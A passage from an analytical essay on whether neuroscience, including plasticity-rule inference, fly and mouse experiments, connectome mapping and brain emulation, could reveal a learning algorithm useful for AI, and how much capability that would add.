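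Mehta and colleagues then tried to recover rules from behaviour alone. A simulated animal accepted or rejected smells over 240 trials, and the method received only the stimuli, choices and rewards. It did fairly well for a simple rule in which the change in connection strength depends on x and the reward. The inferred strengths accounted for 78% to 85% of the variation in the true ones, depending on whether the researchers wrote g as a sum or as a small network.

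For a more complicated rule, xywr − 0.05r, the figure was only 27% to 41%. Yet the fitted models predicted the simulated animal's choices better for this rule than in any other case that Mehta and colleagues highlight. They closed 80% to 84% of the gap between a model that never learns and a perfect prediction, compared with 62% to 65% for the simple rule. A researcher with only the behavioural data would therefore have trusted these models most, even though they described the synapses least accurately.

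More behavioural data didn't solve this problem. When Mehta and colleagues increased the number of trials from 30 to 1,920, the fit to the choices roughly doubled, from 40% to 80%, but the match to the connection strengths fell from 79% to 64%. They suspect the method was overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. Someone planning to reuse the rule in an AI should therefore check how well it predicts the effects of a new intervention, because success at predicting more of the same behaviour could be misleading.

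The method's first biological application used 18 fruit flies. Each fly walked through a Y-shaped arena with different smells in two of its arms, and its chance of a reward depended on which smell it chose. The probabilities changed every 80 trials. Flies suit this work because biologists have mapped the mushroom body, the region where a fly learns about smells, and earlier experiments had suggested which signals its synapses use. The model needed only one layer of connections that could change.

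As expected, the fitted rule strengthened connections that were active when a reward arrived. It also contained a term that earlier methods couldn't detect:

Δw = αxr − βw

The second part makes every connection fade, and stronger connections fade faster. If β were 0.05 per trial, a connection that received no further reward would lose about half its strength in 14 trials. Adding this term improved the fit across the flies (p = 0.00005), and the term is consistent with experiments in which flies actively forget what they have learned. Another term, which compared each reward with the fly's recent average, improved the fit for most flies, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.067).

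Mehta and colleagues also fitted the model to the early part of each fly's choices and tested it on the rest. It worked almost as well as before for some flies, but for others it did worse than a model that never learned. The fading term had the same sign in both groups. The finding that flies forget is therefore believable, but the rest of the formula is provisional.

### A rule that works over seconds

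Some of the best evidence about learning rules in mammals comes from experiments that didn't search through formulas. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Bittner and colleagues reported in 2017 that a cell can come to fire at its spot through behavioural timescale plasticity, a form of plasticity that works over seconds.

According to *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, many researchers had for decades considered Hebbian plasticity the main or even the only mechanism in most brain regions. Hebbian plasticity usually requires both neurons to be repeatedly active within tens of milliseconds of each other. In the hippocampal rule, the trigger is instead a plateau potential, a long electrical event in the receiving neuron's dendrites, and a single plateau can be enough. The review *Synaptic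 plasticity through a naturalistic lens* explains that the plateau strengthens inputs that were active within seconds before or after it.

Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, modelled this with eligibility traces, temporary marks that activity leaves at a synapse. They used one trace for strengthening and another for weakening. A version with only the first is

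Δw = η · P · e

where P is the plateau and e is the trace. Suppose the trace fades with a time constant of 2 seconds. A synapse that was active 1 second before the plateau still has e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of its trace, so it strengthens considerably. A Hebbian rule with a time constant of 20 milliseconds would leave e^(−50), which is effectively nothing.

This rule makes two odd predictions. Because the trace lasts for a fixed time, a mouse that is running fast when the plateau occurs should end up with a place cell that responds over a longer stretch of track. The cell should also start firing before the mouse reaches the point where the plateau occurred. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports both effects. It also reports that silent cells became place cells in a single lap, after an average of about 23 laps.

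In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single cells as mice explored a virtual environment. The cells came to stably represent the places where they had been activated. The researchers had chosen those places, which rules out the explanation that the cells were going to respond there anyway.

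The hippocampal rule should interest anyone who wants AI to learn from single experiences, but it exposes a weakness in fitting formulas. If g includes only the activity of the past few milliseconds, no choice of coefficients will produce a rule that works over seconds. The version of the equation that Mehta and colleagues used has no traces of this kind, and they list the lack of complex dependence on time as one of its limitations. Researchers can add a trace once they know one exists, but they found this one by accident, when they discovered a form of plasticity that wasn't on the standard list of rules.

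### Two rules in one neuron

The equation for g also assumes that all the synapses it covers follow one rule. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found that this can be false even within a single cell. They studied pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the cortex while animals learned. On the basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb suggested. On the apical dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if their neighbours on the branch were active at the same time.

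These patterns could have been coincidental, so Wright and colleagues prevented the neurons from firing. Strengthening on the basal dendrites diminished, while the apical dendrites were unaffected. The experiment supports two separate rules:

basal: Δw = g₁(x, y, …)

apical: Δw = g₂(x, activity of neighbouring synapses, …)

The second rule contains a quantity that isn't in the original equation. To use it, a programmer would need to know which synapses are neighbours, but the inputs to a neuron in most artificial networks have no position. A method that averaged over the whole neuron would fit a mixture of the two rules and might describe neither.

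Takaki Komiyama, who led the study, says in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns* that it "fundamentally changes" how scientists understand credit assignment. That claim is too strong for what the experiment measured. The experiment shows that synapses on different branches respond to different events, but not how either group gets information about whether its change would improve the animal's behaviour. The result does make a single compact rule for the cortex less likely, though two areas of cortex could still use the same pair of rules.

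### A teaching signal for each neuron

Mark Harnett's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked directly for something like δ. If the brain only broadcasts a reward signal, every neuron should receive the same signal, but if it assigns credit more as backpropagation does, neurons with opposite effects on the outcome should receive opposite signals.

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to control the angle of a striped pattern with two groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. The two groups were mixed together in the same tissue, so a mouse couldn't succeed by making the whole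 area more active. All six mice learned the task, mainly by quietening the neurons that turned the pattern the wrong way.

The researchers filmed calcium in each neuron's distant apical dendrite and in the part of the dendrite near the cell body, which served as a stand-in for the cell body itself. The two signals usually rose together, but not always in the same proportion. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of the distant signal from the size of the near one. If the line predicted 8 units and the distant signal was 10, the difference of +2 suggested that the distant dendrite was receiving extra input of its own.

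In neurons that helped, the dendritic signal was relatively large while the error was shrinking and relatively small while the error was growing, and in neurons that hindered, the pattern was reversed. This reversal appeared in all six mice, and the signals also predicted how each neuron's activity would change during learning. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons couldn't have produced opposite patterns in the two groups.

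The effect was weak in individual events. A program using the dendritic differences could tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones 63% of the time and could predict the outcome before it happened 57% of the time, where chance was 50%. Weak signals can still guide learning if they add up over thousands of events.

To test whether the mice needed the signals, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The neuron-specific signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn normally. This is good evidence that something in the dendrites is necessary for normal learning. But the same inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, which could have impaired learning for other reasons. Nobody measured whether synapses changed in response to the signals. Francioni and colleagues accept that the signals might partly reflect what the neurons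 are computing at the time, and they don't yet know where the signals come from. *Nature* has since published the study, according to MIT.

The dendritic signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was, whereas classical backpropagation sends back the error itself. If the pattern were 40 degrees from the target and moving closer, classical backpropagation would still send back a large error, while the signal in these mice would indicate an improvement. This could help theorists narrow their options, because any theory that requires dendrites to carry the size of the error would need to explain why these signals didn't.

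### From one synapse to a capable learner

Even a perfect formula for one kind of synapse might be of little use to an AI company. Mehta and colleagues recovered Oja's rule almost exactly in simulation, for example, but that rule finds the main pattern of variation in a neuron's inputs, which statisticians could do long before Oja published it in 1982. The fly's rule lets it learn which of two smells brings more reward. Credit assignment is easy there because, in the model, the changing connections are only one step from the choice. Neither rule shows how to train the many layers that a program needs to understand a scene or plan a journey.

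A builder would also need to know how the brain produces the signals that enter the formula. The hippocampal rule takes the timing of plateaus as given and doesn't explain what determines it. In the cortex, something has to send each dendrite the right signal. If a circuit elsewhere computes those signals, that circuit may do most of the computation needed for learning, and the synapse may only apply the result.

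The amount left to measure depends on how many rules there are. Harris and Shepherd's six broad classes of cortical neuron allow 36 pairings of sending and receiving class. If each pairing had its own rule with 81 possible terms, researchers would have to estimate 2,916 coefficients, and more if the rules also varied along the dendrites. Most would probably be zero, but nobody knows which. Recordings that follow the same neurons through learning, with well-chosen interventions, are much harder to get than the computing power to analyze them. Mehta and colleagues report that fitting a network with about a million synapses over 1,000 time steps takes two hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

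So far, no learning rule both has strong biological evidence and has been shown to learn hard tasks. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* tries to meet both requirements. It starts from deep learning, proposes a mechanism that cortical cells could carry out, and uses it to explain several experimental findings, including neuron-specific error signals in dendrites. A better test will be whether experiments confirm the theory's predictions about inhibitory cells, since theorists can usually find some explanation for results they already have. For the cortex, using theory to propose complete algorithms and recordings to rule out the wrong ones looks more promising than fitting a formula to data from scratch.

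There may be no single correct rule to infer. *Memories by a thousand rules* (2024), a conference abstract, describes a search that found thousands of combinations of rules able to support learning and memory in large simulated networks of spiking neurons. Mehta and colleagues cite another study in which quite different rules produced nearly the same activity. This is discouraging for a neuroscientist who wants to know which rule the brain uses, but an engineer would need only one that works. If thousands work, though, an automated search might find one without any brain data.

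## Would a complete wiring map or simulation reveal how the brain learns?

If thousands of learning rules would suffice, a laboratory might prefer to copy a brain's wiring instead of inferring its learning rule. Byrnes thinks this would mostly copy the equivalent of a trained model and give only indirect evidence about the procedure that produced it. Similarly, an AI company that stole a rival's weights would know the network's architecture and could run the model, but it would have to guess how the rival had trained it.

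A wiring map still provides useful indirect evidence, because it shows which kinds of neuron connect and where on each neuron the connections are. For example, according to several theories of credit assignment, teaching signals must reach the apical dendrites. A map could show whether fibres from a suitable area end there. Finding none would be strong evidence against those theories, although any fibres it did show might not carry teaching signals.

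### Clues to learning in a finished map

A map might even contain evidence about the learning rule. Two connected neurons in the cortex typically share four or five synapses, and all of these have experienced roughly the same sending and receiving activity, x and y. Under Hebb's rule they always grow by the same amount. If two of them start with strengths of 0.2 and 0.6, the gap between them stays at 0.4. Oja's rule also weakens each synapse in proportion to its strength, so the gap shrinks. If each learning event removes 5% of it, the gap after 50 events is

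0.4 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03

Biologists who map worm nervous systems already estimate a synapse's strength from its size. If a map of the cortex showed that synapses joining the same two neurons nearly always matched in size, plain Hebbian growth would look unlikely.

But the sizes wouldn't distinguish Oja's rule from backpropagation. In backpropagation each change is η · x · δ, and synapses between the same two neurons share both x and δ. With a similar fading term, their sizes would also converge. The comparison also assumes all the synapses follow one rule, but Wright and colleagues found different rules on different branches of the same cell. A finished map can therefore eliminate some rules, but it probably can't identify the right one.

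Mapping a brain before and after it learned something would be far more informative. Electron microscopy can't do this, because it requires killing the animal and slicing its brain. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but wiring also differs between individuals for reasons other than training. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that even in the worm *C. elegans*, known for its uniform nervous system, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals of the same age and sex. If learning to avoid a smell changed 50 of a worm's 5,000 or so chemical synapses, researchers would need to map many worms to distinguish those changes from individual differences.

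### What MICrONS set out to find

MICrONS, the US intelligence programme that inspired Flourish, was a direct attempt to get better AI from a piece of cortex. IARPA, which funded it, wanted software that could recognise patterns as well as its human analysts. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* lists one-shot learning, in which a system learns a new category from a single example, among the programme's goals. IARPA expected participants to discover the brain's learning rules, among other things, and use them in new algorithms. Jacob Vogelstein, who ran the programme, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning". IARPA committed $100 million and recruited three teams to study a cubic millimetre of brain, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

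In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, gave the wiring and activity of every neuron in a cubic millimetre of brain tissue as an example of something impossible to ask for. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to providing it. They recorded the activity of about 76,000 excitatory neurons in one mouse while it watched film clips and moving patterns. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days, with staff working in shifts around the clock to stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes imaged the slices over about six months, producing 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data.

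At Princeton, software traced more than 200,000 cells and detected about 500 million synapses, and people corrected the tracing of some neurons. Researchers can match the films to the map to look up what a neuron responded to and which cells it connected with.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) examined the idea that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Bae and colleagues report that this pattern holds across layers and visual areas. Hebb's rule would produce it, since neurons that respond to the same things are often active together. But the neurons might instead respond alike because they are connected, or chemical cues might have connected them before the mouse opened its eyes.

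The data can't settle this because the experiment didn't track learning. The mouse watched videos with its head held still while researchers recorded its neurons over about a week. They know how the neurons responded that week and what the synapses looked like afterwards, but not how any synapse changed. Recordings made during visual learning, as envisaged in a diagram on IARPA's summary sheet, would have been better evidence about learning rules.

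IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) reports that the teams delivered image-recognition algorithms that coped better with noise at the end of the programme, and that in 2019 one algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art. It doesn't describe a learning algorithm or claim that anyone achieved human-like one-shot learning. This counts against expecting a quick result from Flourish's similar research. It is weaker evidence about what careful analysis could find, because people are still correcting the map. More analysis could reveal a good deal about the cortex's architecture, but it can't supply the missing measurements of learning.

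### Programs that predict a mouse's neurons

The same data helped researchers build a program, often called a digital twin, that predicts how a particular animal's neurons will respond to something it hasn't seen. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. One part of the network uses the position of the mouse's eyes to compute what it can see, and another accounts for its running and pupil size. A shared core processes the video, and a final part converts the core's output into a prediction for each neuron.

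To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts. They measured accuracy as

(correlation between prediction and recording) / (highest correlation a perfect model could achieve)

The correction is necessary because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the mouse sees the same clip. If a perfect model could achieve a correlation of only 0.6, a model with a correlation of 0.39 would score 0.65. Models of new mice passed 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recordings with the shared core, compared with more than an hour without it. The models also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although Wang and colleagues had trained them only on natural videos.

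This is an impressive copy of what the visual cortex does, but engineers built its core from standard AI components and used a standard training procedure to adjust its weights until the predictions matched the recordings. If the mouse later learned that vertical stripes meant danger, the twin would keep predicting the mouse's old responses. A laboratory could fit a new twin each day while a mouse was learning and compare the twins to see how thousands of responses changed. Nayebi and colleagues found this kind of evidence useful for telling learning rules apart.

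Some neuroscientists would regard a good enough twin as a form of understanding. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, suggest that researchers understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity, predict what happens when they silence a neuron or cut a connection, and generate artificial wiring maps that look real. They think evolution's accumulated accidents make brains hard to explain in a way a person can follow. Their standard would be useful in medicine, where predicting a drug's effect matters more than a simple theory.

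However, this standard could be too easy to meet if the goal is to extract a learning algorithm. A program can generate convincing photographs of 50-year-old faces without modelling how people age. Similarly, a program might generate realistic maps of adult cortex without containing the process that turns a newborn's cortex into an adult's.

### Simulated worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* is the longest-running test of what researchers can learn from a complete wiring map. It is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986 after about 15 years of work. It also learns, becoming more attracted to smells it has encountered with food and avoiding chemicals and temperatures it associates with harm.

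Forty years later, no simulation based on the map is known to reproduce this learning. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but learning is still a goal. BAAIWorm, a more advanced simulation from 2024, contains detailed models of 136 neurons, a body with 96 muscles and a simulated environment that affects what the neurons do next. The only behaviour it currently covers is following a chemical trail by zigzagging, much as a real worm does.

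A wiring map doesn't determine what the neurons will do. For example, how long activity lasts in a group of neurons that excite one another depends on the strength of their connections. The same five synapses on a map could be weak or strong, depending on how many receptors they contain. In a circuit this simple, recording one neuron as its activity fades would reveal the connection strength. But if two inputs always fire together, observation alone can't show how much each contributes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experimenters to switch neurons on individually and record how the others respond.

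Research in worms suggests that a wiring map alone is an unreliable guide to how signals travel between neurons. Randi and colleagues measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm can make more than 300 small signalling proteins, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

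Researchers can also train a network on recordings of neural activity without using the wiring map. Simeon and colleagues trained one on data from 284 worms, and it could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data, that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A network that could do this would not necessarily contain the worm's way of learning.

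The fruit fly is a harder case, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Researchers now have complete maps of a female's brain and a male's central nervous system. Simulations of the entire brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. Flies don't have to learn to feed or groom, so a simulation can get these behaviors right without being able to learn.

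Most brain simulations also leave out the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, such as the dopamine that signals reward in a fly's brain. Modellers could add dopamine and the learning rule that Mehta and colleagues fitted to flies choosing between smells. Their simulated fly might then learn which smell brings sugar. But the rule came from experiments on behaviour, and the map would only help the modellers decide which synapses to apply it to.

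Giving the simulated fly a body wouldn't change this. If it walked around a virtual room and cleaned its antennae, that would be good evidence that signals from its brain produced sensible movements, provided the modellers hadn't programmed the movements separately. To test learning, they would have to let it find sugar near a particular smell, then check whether it later returned to that smell because its synapses had changed.

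An emulation project could meet its own goals without showing how the brain learns. The online edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists what a "minimal brain emulation" must have, including nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring and realistic timing, but the list doesn't include synapses that change with experience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. That could happen without anyone finding out much about how animals such as flies learn. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, owns shares in Eon Systems and so has a financial interest in the field's success.

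### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether measuring everything in a system would be enough to explain how it works, using a device that engineers already understood completely. The device was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon, mapped the connections among all 3,510 transistors, and used the map to build a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

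Jonas and Kording treated the three games as behaviours and recorded every transistor while each game started up. They knew the correct explanation, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two numbers, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. They then tested how much of this explanation they could recover with standard neuroscience methods.

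| Method | What they found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Groups that hold values, invert signals or control the chip's small internal stores | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how it computes |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games | Transistors that stopped only one game weren't specialised for that game |
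| Compare activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that looked like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences between parts of the chip | The method missed other influences that certainly exist |
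| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | They didn't show how the chip processes an instruction |

The removal experiment shows most clearly how this can mislead. Some transistors were essential for one game and unnecessary for the others because they performed simple operations, such as addition, that the game needed while starting up. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that the chip contained a part for playing *Donkey Kong*. Someone could make the same mistake about a neuron that seems essential for recognising faces.

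An obvious objection is that brains and chips are organised differently. A few people designed the chip to do one thing after another, with each transistor connected at only three points. Brains evolved, do an enormous number of things at once, and can often work around damage. Neuroscientists also have some reason to think neighbouring neurons do related jobs, which could make recordings from them more informative than recordings from transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains requires caution, but they point out that the chip should have been easier to understand, because it has one type of component, behaves identically every time and allows any experiment. They also note that neurons within a single brain area often respond in very different ways.

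Jonas and Kording's experiments were also cruder than good neuroscience, since they used only three games and recorded only the start of each. An experimenter who could make the chip do nothing but add numbers would have had a much better chance of finding the adding circuit by removing transistors. Jonas and Kording agree, though they doubt that anyone can find a task that requires only one function of a brain.

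The more important difference for learning is that a processor's wiring never changes, so it has no learning rule to discover. Jonas and Kording also wanted to explain how the finished machine works at every level, which is a higher standard than an engineer would need to meet. Byrnes's comparison with image-recognition networks suggests that neuroscientists might discover how the visual cortex learned to see without being able to explain how an adult's visual cortex works.

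The chip study is good evidence that a complete dataset won't reveal an algorithm on its own. Someone has to think of a possible algorithm and then look for it, as a person who knew about binary arithmetic might look for an adding circuit. Byrnes similarly thinks that understanding part of a brain requires observations, an idea of what that part is for, an idea of an algorithm that could do it, and a great deal of work to fit them together. He compares this with the approach of Astera's Dileep George, which is an encouraging sign for George's team.

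### Whether an emulation needs understanding

Researchers simulated the chip using only its wiring map and the behaviour of a single transistor, without having to explain what any group of transistors was for. Supporters of emulation can hope to simulate brains the same way, in which case a working copy might come before any theory of learning.

Byrnes thinks the comparison with chips shows why this is impractical. He says today's fastest computer couldn't simulate *Pong*, a 1972 arcade game, in real time by calculating what every transistor does. Jonas and Kording's simulation was also too slow for anyone to play a game for a reasonable time. Yet any cheap computer can run a version of *Pong* written from its rules. Byrnes thinks a practical brain simulation would likewise have to reproduce the logic of the brain's algorithms, which someone would first have to understand.

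Supporters can reply that they intend to simulate simplified neurons, not every molecule. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain this way would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them could hold the whole model. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, though with greatly simplified biology. The shorter summary of the report concludes that the main barrier is data, not computing hardware.

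This answers Byrnes's point about speed but not his point about understanding, because someone still has to choose what to simplify. That choice is particularly risky for learning, because a program that represents each synapse as a single number may pass signals on fairly realistically while leaving out the receptors and enzymes that would change the number. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

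Training could fill some of the gaps. The properties of most of the worm's synapses were unknown, so BAAIWorm used a program to search for values that made the simulated activity resemble recordings. Jain and Lichtman hope to do something similar for larger circuits by recording from some neurons in a mapped piece of tissue and using AI to estimate what they couldn't measure. This would produce a better copy of the brain at one moment, but it wouldn't recover the learning rule unless the recordings also covered learning.

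A developer could instead copy the wiring of a cortex, add backpropagation and train the result on useful tasks. The system would learn, though not the way a brain does. This is close to what worries Benson-Tilsen, but Byrnes is less concerned. He thinks the important ability is to work out something new, and a poor emulation that only applied what the brain's owner knew would add little to what language models can do.

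They would have more to disagree about if the cortex's wiring turned out to be a much better starting point for training than a transformer. The MICrONS map is public, so AI researchers can already test designs based on it. A design that worked very well would make AI more capable without revealing the brain's learning rule, and Byrnes's distinction between the map and the algorithm would then offer less protection than he expects.

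### The cost of larger maps

Earlier projects to simulate larger brains produced useful tools and data, but several of their original aims proved harder than expected. The Blue Brain Project began trying to simulate a rodent's brain in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion. Mapping has made steadier progress. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

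At $100 a neuron, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also larger and more elaborate than a young fish's, so the cost at today's prices could be higher. Asimov Press reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million, with another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer AI can reduce the cost of checking to about the cost of imaging. To meet the shorter summary's budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one, the price would have to fall to about $14 a neuron for the mouse and just over $1 for the human.

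Storage would be another problem. The two editions of the report give different figures, from 1 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), for the data from imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report.

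Even with unlimited money, a human map would lack the recordings that make the mouse data useful. Surgeons can record single neurons only in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons, and only in small areas. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues would fill the gap by predicting neural activity from the brain's structure, testing this first in small animals. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the report, thinks human emulation is probably a few decades away.

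The same approach might work for learning if researchers could find out how a synapse's structure and molecules predict the way it will change. They would need to map enough animals that had learned something to separate the effects of learning from ordinary differences between individuals. The shorter summary lists a project to record and map 5 to 20 insects among those costing $10 million or more. If half of the insects learned a task first, researchers could probably find out more about how brains learn by comparing the two groups than from a single human map costing thousands of times as much.

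## How much capability would the algorithm add, and how fast?

If experiments like these eventually revealed a learning algorithm, its value to AI would depend on how much better it learned than developers' current methods. People who expect a large gain usually point out that children learn from little experience. How quickly the gain arrived would depend more on how much computing power the algorithm required, and a reasonable range for that spans a factor of 10,000.

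### A child's words and a model's text

Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day will have met about

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million

words by the age of 18. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compares a similar figure with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) that developers use to train a leading language model. At 20 trillion tokens, the model gets roughly 100,000 times as much text as the person. Driving shows a smaller gap. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Patel estimates that even if this included everything the teenager had learned about the physical world since birth, Waymo and Tesla would still have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

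These ratios overstate what a better algorithm could contribute, because people also have other advantages, such as what they already know. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise its objects by sight. People finished the original in under 2 minutes but took over 20 minutes with the redrawn version. Similar changes to a smaller game made little difference to a curiosity-driven program, which had no such knowledge.

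Evolution could have supplied some of this knowledge, but probably not most of it. Patel points out that the genome holds a few gigabytes at most, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and objectives for learning.

If everything a child sees, hears and touches also counts as data, Patel's estimate for a childhood rises to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which the essay suggests could match a leading model's training data. However, people born blind or deaf get far less of this data, and their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) is often normal, as Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern also considers whether children learn quickly because they choose what to explore. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but he finds what children actually choose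 to explore unimpressive.

Then there is the brain's size. Larger models need less text to do equally well, and the brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A widely used formula suggests how much this could help:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and the last two terms are equal, as they roughly are when developers have divided a computing budget well between model size and text. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last term could double without increasing the error. Developers could then divide D by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Patel gets about the same answer from the published constants and concludes that human learning must follow a different curve.

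The essay argues that these advantages, together with the brain's apparent use of a model of the world for planning, are enough to explain the gap. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes proposes a fairer test, which would give any existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. He says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, someone would have used it instead of the harder methods used to build self-driving cars.

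The essay's author replies that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program might do it with about two years of varied driving, and gives this a 60% chance. The larger program would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Until someone tries this, Byrnes has the stronger argument about what AI can do now, but he hasn't shown that the missing piece is a learning rule.

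### Which gaps have narrowed

AI has become much better at learning from a few examples when it has the right background knowledge. A language model can pick up a new notation from a single example, or use unfamiliar software after reading its manual once. According to the essay, recent results on ARC-AGI, a series of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles, show the same trend. Models with richer background knowledge seem to need less data to work out a new pattern.

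Some programs without that background have also become efficient. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. On a scale where 1 is the human baseline, its average score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. It learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, which replaces extra play with extra computation. It still did badly at some games that require long exploration. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the real game. It trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play, built its own simulation and practised there. It did substantially better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data.

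The gap in continual learning has narrowed less. The essay predicts that a full solution will need a way to move what a model learns from a conversation or its notes into its weights, and a world model in which the system can practise. According to the essay, nobody has yet demonstrated such a world model that covers as many subjects as language models do.

How much this holds AI back is unclear. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi thinks Patel has been too pessimistic about progress without continual learning. Patel now says that companies can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" in training, because they can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Suppose expert examples of one office skill cost $50 million, and customers use the skill a billion times. The training data then costs five cents per use, even if a human trainee could learn the skill from a thousandth of the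 examples.

An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore add the most capability where nobody can collect the examples in advance. A rare disease has few patients, a company's private procedures may exist in only one office, and a new scientific problem has no worked solutions. These uses are valuable, but they are a smaller gain than the 100,000-fold ratio suggests.

### A lifetime of learning as a training run

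*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the brain's computation at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years. The estimate is based on four methods and consultations with more than 30 experts. One method, which adds up the work of the brain's signalling and learning mechanisms, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 10²² to 10²⁶ over 30 years of learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the 10²⁴ estimate for a person.

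Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects brain-like AI to need a thousandth of the training computation that language models were using in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is 2 × 10²² operations, which is near the bottom of the range. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch, though he expects researchers to use closer to ten Nvidia H100 chips.

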